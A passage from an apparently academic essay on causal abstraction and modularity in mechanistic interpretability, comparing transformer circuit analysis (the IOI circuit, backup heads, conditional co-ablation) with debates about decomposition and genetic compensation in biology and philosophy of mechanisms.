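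One solution is to restrict ω to treatments that preserve the ratio. Another is to keep LDL and HDL as separate variables. Merging is harmless when the merged values have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at any red target. The bird pecks whether an experimenter paints the target crimson or scarlet, so "red" is a good variable for explaining its behavior.

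Merging *N* and *K* was safe because *Y* depends only on their sum. If *Y* were *N* + 2*K*, setting the merged variable *M* to 1 would be ambiguous, since *Y* would be 1 if *N* = 1 and *K* = 0, but 2 if *N* = 0 and *K* = 1. A variable such as "the combined output of the name movers" would be ambiguous in the same way if later heads respond differently to different name movers.

### When modularity carries over

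If the match is exact, modularity carries over for the interventions that ω covers. The simple model's equations stay fixed by definition when someone sets one of its variables, and the match guarantees that the network's simplified states obey them. But if ω covers only changes to the input, the rule *Y* = *N* passes, because it holds for both values of *T*. To detect the failure, the experimenter has to set *N* to a value from a different input. If the simple model has several internal variables, the experimenter also has to set them jointly, because setting them one at a time can miss an interaction.

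Overlapping groups create another difficulty. Suppose a simple model treats *P* = *N* + *K* and *Q* = *N* as separate variables. Overwriting *N* to change *Q* also changes *P*, even if the model has no arrow from *Q* to *P*. Constructive abstraction excludes such cases.

Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so researchers measure how closely the two agree. Geiger and colleagues define a general measure in which the researcher chooses how to compare two states, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and how to combine the results. The most common version, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of activation patches for which the network's output matches the simple model's output under the corresponding intervention.

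An average like this can hide a complete failure of modularity. If the original and second inputs are independent and *T* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each, the rule *Y* = *N* scores 75%, because it fails only when an input with *T* = 1 receives *N* from one with *T* = 0. If only one test in a hundred has that combination, the score is 99%, but the rule is still wrong every time someone switches off an active *N*. Beckers and Halpern, with Frederick Eberhardt, proposed using the largest error over all interventions. By that standard the rule's error is 1, the largest possible when outputs are 0 or 1. The largest error is more useful than the average to someone who plans to ablate *N*.

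Even an exact match does not guarantee that a component keeps its role when other components change. In the modular equation *Y* = *N* + *T*(1 − *N*), for example, the effect of *N* on *Y* depends on *T*.

Later formal work keeps the requirement that simplifying a model and intervening on it give the same result in either order. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities instead of equations, so it compares the distributions that result from interventions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) recasts abstraction in category theory and treats constructive abstraction as the deterministic case. These frameworks define when a map between models is acceptable. Choosing among acceptable maps is a separate problem, and Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had no criterion for it.

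### The objection from flexible maps

Trained networks seldom store one concept per neuron, so researchers recode a layer's activations into new variables, replace one variable with the value it takes on another input, and convert the result back into activations. The recoding must be invertible so that it loses no information. Distributed alignment search usually restricts it to a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, for interventions whose values come from other inputs. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

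- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough variables, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

Because each input produces distinct activations, an arbitrary map can in effect look up what the algorithm would compute and select activations that produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

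Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. For the IOI task, they used an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with random weights. The largest of these models begins to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely.

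An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the theorem, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also create causal connections that the network does not use. One of their examples is a nonsensical rule that a verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman". To see how a map could support it, suppose two numbers describe the network's state. The first, *g*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no influence on the verb. The second, *n*, is −1 for a singular subject, and the verb is plural only if *n* is positive. Now recode the state as

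*u* = *g*
*v* = *n* − *g*

For "the man", *u* is −1 and *v* is 0. Changing *u* to its value for "the woman" while keeping *v* at 0 gives *g* = 1 and *n* = *v* + *u* = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The new variable *u* is just gender, but the number changes with it because *v* is held fixed instead of *n*.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that made this rule appear to work in Pythia-1B. They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, where the hypothesis was plausible. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one to the tens column, and the model might contain a variable for the carry. Rotations had failed to find one, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace that behaved like the carry. Replacing its value with one from a sum without a carry would turn 91 into 81. However, deleting the subspace lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1%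 to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model hardly relies on the supposed carry variable, because, as they note, other components might have compensated for the deletion.

### Replies based on generalization

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's consequence but argue that it is less of a problem than it appears. On their account, a network implements every algorithm that some map connects to it, since an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But to be a good explanation, an algorithm should also predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs, and perhaps after further training.

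For example, suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child compares the pairs as the simple model does, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that only works for the original pictures gives no reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues have evidence that this criterion can exclude some maps. Their non-linear map for IOI had low accuracy when the test prompts used names that did not occur in the training prompts. However, their maps generalized to unseen prompts of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set is too weak to exclude them. The reply is persuasive, but accepting it means accepting that matching an algorithm under intervention does not by itself explain a network.

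In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also treat such a match as necessary but not sufficient. They test whether two networks share an algorithm, without choosing one in advance, by comparing the networks' internal representations. For this comparison, they create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, assuming that the variants keep the same interpretation. On IOI, Pythia models resembled one another much more than they resembled GPT-2 models, which agrees with earlier circuit studies.

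The assumption about variants can fail when a network has backups. In the *T*, *N*, *K* system, ablating *K* alone doesn't change the output on any input, so a researcher could easily leave *K* out of the circuit. But the rule *Y* = *N* is modular only in the variant with *K* ablated, where it holds even when someone sets *N* to 0.

### Whether a modularity requirement would restrict the maps

Requiring the high-level model to be modular would not exclude contrived maps because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, the control these maps provide is always "suitably modular". After any invertible recoding, we can define an intervention that sets one new variable and leaves the equations for the others unchanged.

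Geiger and colleagues make this precise with an intervention algebra. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. They describe variables that meet these conditions as "separable components with distinct mechanisms". The digits of a number qualify: starting from 472, setting the tens digit to 0 and the last digit to 5 gives 405 in either order. Flipping a switch does not qualify as an intervention in this algebra, because a second flip undoes the first.

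These conditions are weaker than they sound, because they constrain the recoded interventions and not what an experimenter has to do to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs. *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, and *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies *D*₂ and ignores *D*₁. Now define

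*B*₁ = *D*₁
*B*₂ = 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂, and 0 otherwise

*B*₂ then indicates whether the second pair matches, and the output is "yes" exactly when *B*₁ = *B*₂. The recoded circuit is the simple model from the start of this section, and it is modular. But to set *B*₁ to 0, the experimenter has to fix *D*₁ at 0 and also replace the function that computes *D*₂ with one that gives the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Overwriting *D*₁ alone would not affect the output.

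The same method can make the rule *Y* = *N* hold, if "setting *N* to 0" means setting both *N* and *K* to 0. The high-level model then becomes modular because the map changes what counts as an intervention on *N*.

A modularity requirement would restrict the maps if it also applied to low-level interventions. To set one high-level variable, the experimenter could then overwrite only the parts of the network assigned to it and would have to leave every other part's function unchanged. This would exclude both the recoded circuit and the rescue of *Y* = *N*. However, the requirement is too strict if the parts are single neurons. In a network trained to compare pairs, Geiger and colleagues found no groups of neurons that matched the simple model directly, but they found a match after rotating a layer's activations.

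A compromise would be to allow recoding within the output of one component, such as an attention head, but not across components. This would still prevent an intervention on a name mover from silently resetting its backups, but it would not stop a map from linking two unrelated directions within the same vector, as in the gender example. A researcher could detect such a link by changing each direction separately and checking whether the network's answer depends on it.

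## Mechanistic explanation without modular parts

Biologists also have to decide how to divide a system into parts, and they can rarely change one variable without changing others. Philosophers disagree about whether strong interaction among the parts rules out a mechanistic explanation or only makes it harder to find.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One of his examples is heat flow in a building. Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The cubicles are at 24° and 20° in the first room, and at 14° and 10° in the second. Within minutes, the first room settles at about 22° and the second at about 12°, and we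 can predict each temperature without knowing about the other room. Over a day, both rooms drift towards 17°, and we need only the average temperature of each room to predict this drift.

Simon also explains why such systems should be common, using a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per part, the first watchmaker completes nine of every ten subassemblies he starts, and the second completes about one watch in 23,000 attempts. Evolution should therefore favour systems built from stable subassemblies.

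This argument gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in a transformer, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't need to assemble finished parts. A forward pass also has no separate fast and slow timescales. The closest counterpart is weak coupling between components, which is present in only some parts of the IOI circuit. For example, a name mover's output has nearly the same effect when one S-inhibition head changes, but not when the rest of the network changes.

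### Decomposition, localization and integrated systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Simon's idea among the sources of the modern philosophy of mechanisms. Bechtel and Richardson (1993) built on it in *Discovering Complexity*, their study of how life scientists find mechanisms. Decomposition divides a system's overall activity into component tasks, and localization assigns those tasks to physical parts. Both heuristics assume that nature is decomposable to a significant degree, so they can fail. According to *Network analyses in systems biology*, the book's 2010 edition gives biological networks with extensive feedback as cases where this assumption may be false.

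Bechtel and Richardson also describe a typical path of discovery, which Bechtel (1997) illustrates with research on language in *Dynamics and Decomposition*. Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex, a simple localization. Carl Wernicke then identified several language tasks and placed them in different areas. This complex localization assumes that processing runs in one direction. When researchers find feedback among the parts, they arrive at a model of an integrated system.

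The parts of an integrated system need only "first-order independence", which means we can say what each part does even though other parts modulate it. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system. A 1991 model by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible, but different regions still process colour, shape and movement.

The account of the IOI circuit went through a similar revision. The path from duplicate-token heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers is a complex localization. But backup and negative heads respond to the name movers, which makes the circuit more like an integrated system, although a forward pass has no feedback.

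White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity for biochemical pathways. Studying parts in isolation depends instead on "causal law modularity", which requires the local causal laws to stay the same when the parts are put back together. Feedback and nonlinearity alone do not violate this requirement. But White thinks the local laws of pathways are highly sensitive to context, so biochemists may often be unjustified in relying on studies of isolated parts.

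A transformer with frozen weights meets this condition no matter how strongly its components interact. The difficulty is predicting what input an attention head will receive after other components change.

### When a knockout changes nothing

Geneticists often delete a gene and find that the organism looks normal. One possible reason is that the gene was not needed under the test conditions. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, note that deleting about 80% of yeast genes has no obvious effect in a rich medium. They measured growth in more than a thousand tests under chemical and environmental stress, and found that 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect.

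Alternatively, a different part may do the missing gene's job. In a 2001 paper, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguish redundancy, where identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, where structurally different elements can perform it. Degenerate elements may do different things under other conditions. Backup head 10.2 is closer to degeneracy, since it copies both names in the intact network but can partly replace the name movers.

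In *Unsimple Truths* (2009), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that a network of genes may reorganize after one is knocked out, so that the remaining genes interact differently. If it does, the normal organism and the mutant are differently organized systems, and the missing gene's contribution is not simply the difference between them.

An experiment on zebrafish shows how hard it can be to tell what an intervention has done. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied *egfl7*, a gene for a protein in the material around blood vessel cells. Fish with a disabling mutation in the gene had no obvious defects. But when the researchers left the gene intact and injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making the protein, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects.

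To check whether the morpholino was simply toxic, the researchers injected it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7* to block. If toxicity explained the defects, the mutants should have been affected as much as their normal siblings, but they were less sensitive. The researchers then compared gene activity and found that the mutants, unlike the injected fish, made more of several related proteins. Supplying some of these proteins to injected embryos reduced the defects.

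*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) found that cells can trigger this kind of compensation by breaking down the faulty RNA copied from a mutated gene, which increases the activity of related genes. Mutants that made no RNA from the gene did not compensate in this way and had more severe defects.

The second result weakens the case that this compensation is a failure of modularity. The mutation also affected related genes through the faulty RNA, so it was not a clean intervention on the protein in Woodward's sense. If the causal model includes RNA breakdown as a variable, the rule connecting it to related genes can stay the same, much as adding the normalization scale repairs a model of a transformer. Adding a variable would not work for a knockout that changed the rules themselves, the case that concerns Mitchell.

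An organism can respond to the loss of a part in more ways than a frozen network can. After a knockout, a fish can change which genes are active, produce different proteins and develop differently over several days. A transformer with frozen weights only recomputes its activations from the ablated component onwards, and the next forward pass starts afresh. Self-repair in a transformer is therefore weaker evidence of reorganization than compensation in a fish. In both systems, though, the apparent importance of a part depends on how the experimenter removes it.

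### How much modularity an explanation needs

Woodward's 2002 account requires the parts of a mechanism to be independently changeable. Peter Menzies defends a related view in *The Causal Structure of Mechanisms* (2012), representing mechanisms by modular structural equations. A good argument for the requirement is that a mechanistic explanation assigns different tasks to different parts. If disabling one part changed how all the others respond to their inputs, the experiment would not show what that part had been doing, and it would be hard to support the claim that the part had its own task.

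Jaakko Kuorikoski, in *Mechanisms, Modularity and Constitutive Explanation* (2012), weakens the requirement by separating variables from parameters. He argues that in the usual counterexamples, such as Cartwright's carburettor, an experimenter can set each variable without disturbing the equations for the others but can't change each parameter separately. He holds that such a structure still supports causal explanations, but knowing the structure is not enough to explain the properties of the whole system, because it leaves out what ties the parameters together. In a transformer the activations are variables and the weights are parameters, so this view supports explanations of a forward pass more readily than explanations of what fine-tuning will do.

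One can also treat modularity as a matter of degree, which fits Woodward's later view that modularity is a default assumption with exceptions. It is still useful to say that a name mover head has a stable role if its effect varies by only 3%. But if changes to 20 other components each raised the head's effect by 3%, and the increases multiplied, the effect would grow by about 80%. A tolerance that is reasonable for one change may therefore be too generous for an explanation meant to cover all 20.

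In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston rejects what he calls atomism, the assumption that a part must have a fixed role. On an atomist view, we specify what each part does with little reference to the surrounding system, then explain the system by combining the parts. Burnston accepts that complex systems refute atomism but denies that they refute decomposition. His alternative, contextualism, requires that we can say what each part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions across contexts in different ways.

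His main example is area MT of the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as representing motion. MT cells also respond to depth. Their responses predict an animal's judgements of depth, and experimenters can alter those judgements by stimulating the area electrically. Since 94% of the cells respond to both motion and depth, researchers can't keep the single-function view by dividing MT into a motion area and a depth area. Contextualism lets them say that MT represents depth in some contexts and motion in others, and look for the signals that determine which it represents.

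Contextualism suits induction heads, which serve different purposes in different tasks. One could extend it to ablations by treating the loss of another head as a change of context. The negative and backup heads would then count as different parts because they respond differently to the loss of the name movers. But the list of contexts could become unmanageable. If each of the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small can be intact or ablated, a head has about 10⁴³ contexts. Burnston recognizes a version of this problem and answers that researchers should find out which changes of context alter a part's function and which do not. For a transformer, this means finding a short rule, such as the affine law for counterweights. Without such a rule, contextualism lets researchers explain each state separately but doesn't help them predict a new one.

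### Parts that work jointly

In *The Joint Account of Mechanistic Explanation*, Melinda Fagan (2012) argues that it is a mistake to demand a separate contribution from each part. She objects that Craver's causal account of mechanisms does not adequately capture the interactive, nonmodular character of many biological mechanisms. Her alternative emphasizes "jointness", or how interdependent parts work together. For example, an enzyme binds to the molecule it acts on, and the resulting complex catalyses a reaction that neither could catalyse alone, so it would be pointless to ask how much of the reaction is due to each.

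In *The Philosophy of Stem Cells*, a review of Fagan's later book, Ioannidis (2015) doubts that Fagan's account differs from a causal one, because it requires the properties of the parts to "mesh", which sounds like a causal relation. He adds that if every mechanism is a complex of interacting parts, the most inclusive complex is the whole organism, and it is unclear how to tell one mechanism from another.

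Both the proposal and the objection apply to transformers. Joint explanation suits the AND structures in the IOI circuit, where an S-inhibition head depends on the signal from an earlier head. It suits backups less well, because either a name mover or its backup can supply the name, so neither depends on the other in the way an enzyme depends on its target. The final normalization also connects every component that writes at a position, so interaction alone would place nearly all of them in a single complex. The joint account therefore still requires a threshold for how strong an interaction must be.

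### Dynamical and network explanations

A more radical response is to stop explaining some systems by their parts. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder used James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, to argue for dynamical explanation. As the engine speeds up, two arms on a rotating spindle swing outwards and gradually close the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Engine speed and arm angle influence each other continuously, so van Gelder denied that the governor works through components that each perform one operation.

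Bechtel replies that the arms, linkage and valve clearly do different jobs, even if a programmer would have chosen different steps. The governor also passes Woodward's test. If someone holds the arms in place, the engine's speed no longer controls their angle, but the valve still responds to the angle, and the engine still responds to the valve. The parts explain why an equation for the whole system correctly describes its behavior over time.

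Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither localization nor decomposition. Since they take these two strategies to define mechanistic explanation, they conclude that mechanists must either stretch the term or accept exceptions.

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf makes a similar case for network explanations. Some of these rely on the betweenness of a connection, which is the share of a network's shortest paths that pass through it. Suppose a single bridge over a river connects two towns with five road junctions each. Of the 45 pairs of junctions, 25 are on opposite sides of the river, so the bridge's betweenness is 25/45, or 56%. If a second bridge opens and takes half of these routes, the first bridge's betweenness falls to 28%, although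 the bridge itself has not changed. According to Burnston, Rathkopf concludes that such patterns explain the behaviour of large interactive systems better than any description of their individual parts.

David Kaplan and Craver give a reasonable mechanist reply in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a dynamical or mathematical model explains a behaviour only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of a mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among them. Otherwise it only describes the behaviour. Kaplan and Bechtel add that dynamical models can complement mechanistic ones by showing how interacting parts change over time. The betweenness of a bridge meets Kaplan and Craver's condition, because it summarizes how the roads are connected and an engineer can change it by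 opening or closing a road.

This dispute is partly about what to call "mechanistic". But the critics are right that a list of parts with fixed contributions would leave out how the parts are organized, and in a transformer that omission leads to wrong predictions. The mechanists are also right that experimenters can intervene on the organization as well as the parts, for example by freezing the normalization scale.

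### Finding the right parts of a neural network

In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different area does the reverse. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations and often took them as evidence of separate processing routes. But in 1996, David Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations by damaging a single artificial network. Bechtel therefore accepts that a double dissociation alone does not establish separate routes, but he thinks it appears in these networks because different parts do different work.

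He also describes a 1991 system by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, in which a gate chose among three small networks. During training, one network learned to locate a letter and another learned to identify it. No one had assigned these tasks, but the designers had set the boundaries between the networks. Designers also set the boundaries between attention heads, and training may divide the work in ways that don't match them.

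Many researchers therefore look for parts that span multiple heads and neurons. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features it finds depend on the experimenter's settings, and a larger set may split one feature into several. Williams and colleagues argue that this "feature splitting" is a problem only if a network has a single true set of parts. They favour explanatory pluralism, which allows several overlapping models for different purposes, and would judge each model by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

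They use the same idea to reject the charge that interpretability is reductionist. A mechanistic explanation can use several levels, and the lowest need not be the most real. This is a good answer to someone who thinks interpretability researchers must explain everything in terms of neurons, but it doesn't address the worry that parts at every level may change their roles.

A small example shows why changing the parts could help. If *Y* = *c* × *r*, the effect of *c* depends on *r*. Now define two new parts,

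*u* = *c* + *r*
*v* = *c* − *r*

so that *Y* = *u*²/4 − *v*²/4. When *c* is 2 and *r* is 3, *u* is 5, *v* is −1 and *Y* is 6. Raising *u* from 5 to 6 adds 2.75 whatever the value of *v*, so *u* has role invariance with respect to *v*. The interaction between *c* and *r* was real, but it depended on how we had divided the system.

This method fails for the product *c* × *r* × *s*, because no three weighted sums of *c*, *r* and *s* make it additive in the same way. An attention head combines a query, a key and a value, and without the softmax its output would contain three-way products of this kind. More flexible recodings can always succeed, but only because they can make the answer one of the new parts, which explains nothing. The new parts may also be harder to understand. For example, the sum of *c* and *r* has no obvious meaning if *c* indicates whether a name is needed and *r* measures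 how strongly a head copies it.

The proposal that role changes disappear under a better choice of parts is therefore worth testing only under certain restrictions. A researcher should choose the parts using one set of prompts, then measure each part's effect on new prompts while changing the other parts. Each intervention should change only its intended part. The researcher should report changes as a share of each part's effect, because cutting a head into ten pieces would make both the effects and the interactions smaller without making any role more stable.

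The proposal would be less plausible if the new parts' effects varied proportionally as much as those of heads, or were stable only on the prompts used to find the parts. Stable effects would be little evidence for the proposal if they came from merging components until one part contained most of the network. A single failed decomposition would not refute the general claim, since a better one might exist, but repeated failures across tasks and methods would make it less plausible.

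In studies so far, the contributions of whole layers, single heads and single neurons all change when other components are changed, which suggests that choosing larger or smaller parts is not enough to find stable roles. These studies used standard components or pieces of them, so it remains open whether features spread across many components would have more stable roles. Researchers, at least those who want to predict the effect of changing several parts at once, could use the stability of roles to choose among sparse autoencoders that split features differently.

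## What non-modularity means for circuit explanations

Most published explanations of a transformer's behaviour are circuits built from standard components such as attention heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the remaining components still do the task. The result is evidence about the intact network only if those components work in much the same way whether or not the rest is ablated.

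### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the IOI circuit. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when circuit *C* runs with every node outside it ablated, *M* be the full model, and *M* \ *K* be the model with a set of nodes *K* ablated.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*M* \ *K*) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of nodes in the circuit.
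- Minimality: for every node *v* in the circuit, there is a set *K* of other circuit nodes for which |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large.

The IOI circuit is fairly faithful, since its score differs from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%. The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Each sub-circuit is faithful by itself. But if the removed set *K* is the entire first sub-circuit, an explanation that cites only that sub-circuit has no components left, while the model still does the task with the second.

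A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which added one node at a time to *K* to maximize the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of *K*.

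Minimality assumes role invariance, because both terms in its formula come from the circuit running alone. A high score shows that a head matters when the rest of the network is ablated, but the full model relies on the head only if its effect is also present there. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model only when all of the circuit's heads are intact, so it can miss changes in the heads' effects that cancel out. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but ablating whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

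Completeness is a test of role invariance. If the score is zero for every *K*, then

*F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*) = *F*(*C*) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)

so ablating any group of circuit heads has the same effect in the full model as in the isolated circuit. For the worst set that the greedy search found, the two effects must differ by at least 3.09 − 0.46 = 2.63.

### Ablating the circuit and ablating everything

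The largest possible *K* is the circuit itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the comparison for this *K* on the same 1,000 prompt pairs they used for their single-head measurements, replacing each ablated head's output at every position with its output on the corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

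| Circuit heads | Other 118 heads | Fall in logit difference | Approximate logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0 | 3.68 |
| Intact | Ablated | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Ablated | Intact | 4.75 | −1.07 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 3.68 | 0 |

The last column is an estimate. Only attention heads move information between positions, so ablating all of them stops any information about "Mary" or "John" from reaching the final word, and the average logit difference should be close to zero. The other values follow from that.

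When the circuit is intact, the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they lower it by 1.08, pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. It has the same form as the interaction between a single component and its bypass, but here each side is a large group of heads. Ablating everything did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result is not due to a few odd prompts.

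The circuit's own effect changes by the same amount. It is 4.75 when the other heads are running and 2.24 when they are not, so running the circuit alone shows less than half of what its heads contribute in the full network. This dependence is a bigger problem for the explanation than the faithfulness gap of 1.44. The omitted heads help only when the circuit is running, but a reader who sees only the gap might think they make a modest contribution of their own.

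It is less clear why the other heads do harm without the circuit. Some of them may also copy names and, once the S-inhibition heads are gone, favour "John", which appears twice. A researcher could check this by ablating the circuit and then the other heads one at a time.

The gap of 1.44 is also three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues found for the same circuit using mean ablation. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation method as well as on the circuit.

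### Conditional co-ablation

One way to make a circuit more complete is to search for its backups. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a set of primary components that the researcher supplies, such as the three name movers, and scores every other head *u* by

score = size of *u*'s effect with the primaries ablated − size of *u*'s effect with them intact

An effect's size is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so raising every logit equally counts as no effect. A head scores 0.4 if its effect grows from 0.1 to 0.5, but 0 if its effect is 2 in both states. The method needs two runs per candidate, plus one shared run with the primaries ablated, so it takes little compute compared with testing every combination of heads.

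The second state is necessary because a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact network. The proof consists of an example. Let *q* be 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is ablated. Let *b* be a backup and *n* an irrelevant head, both with an output of 1, and let

logit = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

| | Primary intact | Primary ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither *b* nor *n* ablated | 1 | 1 |
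| *b* ablated | 1 | 0 |
| *n* ablated | 1 | 1 |

While *q* is 1, *b* and *n* have the same output, and ablating either one has no effect. A small change in *b* has no effect either, because *b* is multiplied by 1 − *q* = 0. Any score calculated from these three facts therefore gives both heads the same value. Once the primary is ablated, *b* affects the result and *n* still does not.

On the IOI circuit, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941), compared with 66.5% for the best of the tested attribution methods that score each head in the intact network. Ranking heads only by their effects after the name movers were ablated gave 75.8%, because that ranking also places heads that were already important before the ablation near the top.

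The proof covers only information about each head separately. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength follows that of the name movers reached 93%, also without ablation. At least one measurement of the intact network can therefore help identify the known backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether the new heads complete the circuit by comparing how much performance the full model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are ablated. This is a completeness test with the name movers as the only choice of *K*, and with the faithfulness gap subtracted.

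| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after ablation | 0.18 |
| Documented circuit, with its known backups | 0.30 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness, making it lower than the documented circuit's. But the selection with the lowest incompleteness contains only one of the eight known backup heads, while the one from conditional co-ablation contains four. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

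A further test ablated the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups, and compared the results. The logit differences under the two ablations were 0.99 apart on average when conditional co-ablation selected the heads, 1.71 when the heads with the largest effects were selected, and 1.24 when heads were selected at random. The 0.99 is only a modest improvement on random heads, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes it as a close match. The match was better for the whole output distribution.

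No other model has documented backups, so the tests on eight more models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, instead measured how much ablation damaged a model's ability to continue a repeated random sequence. The primaries were each model's four strongest induction heads. Ablating them together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating them together with ten random heads.

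This shows that the method finds heads that matter, but not that conditioning is needed to find them. Ranking heads by their single-ablation effects in the intact network did better on three of the eight models, and a gradient-based method that also uses only the intact network did slightly better on average across model families. Perhaps induction heads have few dormant backups, which would fit Rushing and Nanda's impression that the network does not compensate for their loss.

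### The head that acted and the head that would have

If a backup head would have supplied the same answer anyway, it is not obvious that the name mover caused the model's answer. Philosophers discuss the same problem with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would still say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

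This is a case of preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes that would each have been sufficient, but only one operates because something prevents the other. In overdetermination, both operate, as when lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either would have started alone.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Ablating heads one at a time can find the head that acted but misses the backup that would have acted without it. With overdetermination, this method can miss both heads, and they are harder to search for because neither is already known. Mueller had no confirmed example of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and notes that components' effects usually add up, so each makes some measurable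 difference.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a test that handles the case of Suzy and Billy. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have prevented the outcome, with some set of other variables held at their actual values. The cause must also have no superfluous parts. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because taking it away would not save the bottle, whichever facts we held fixed.

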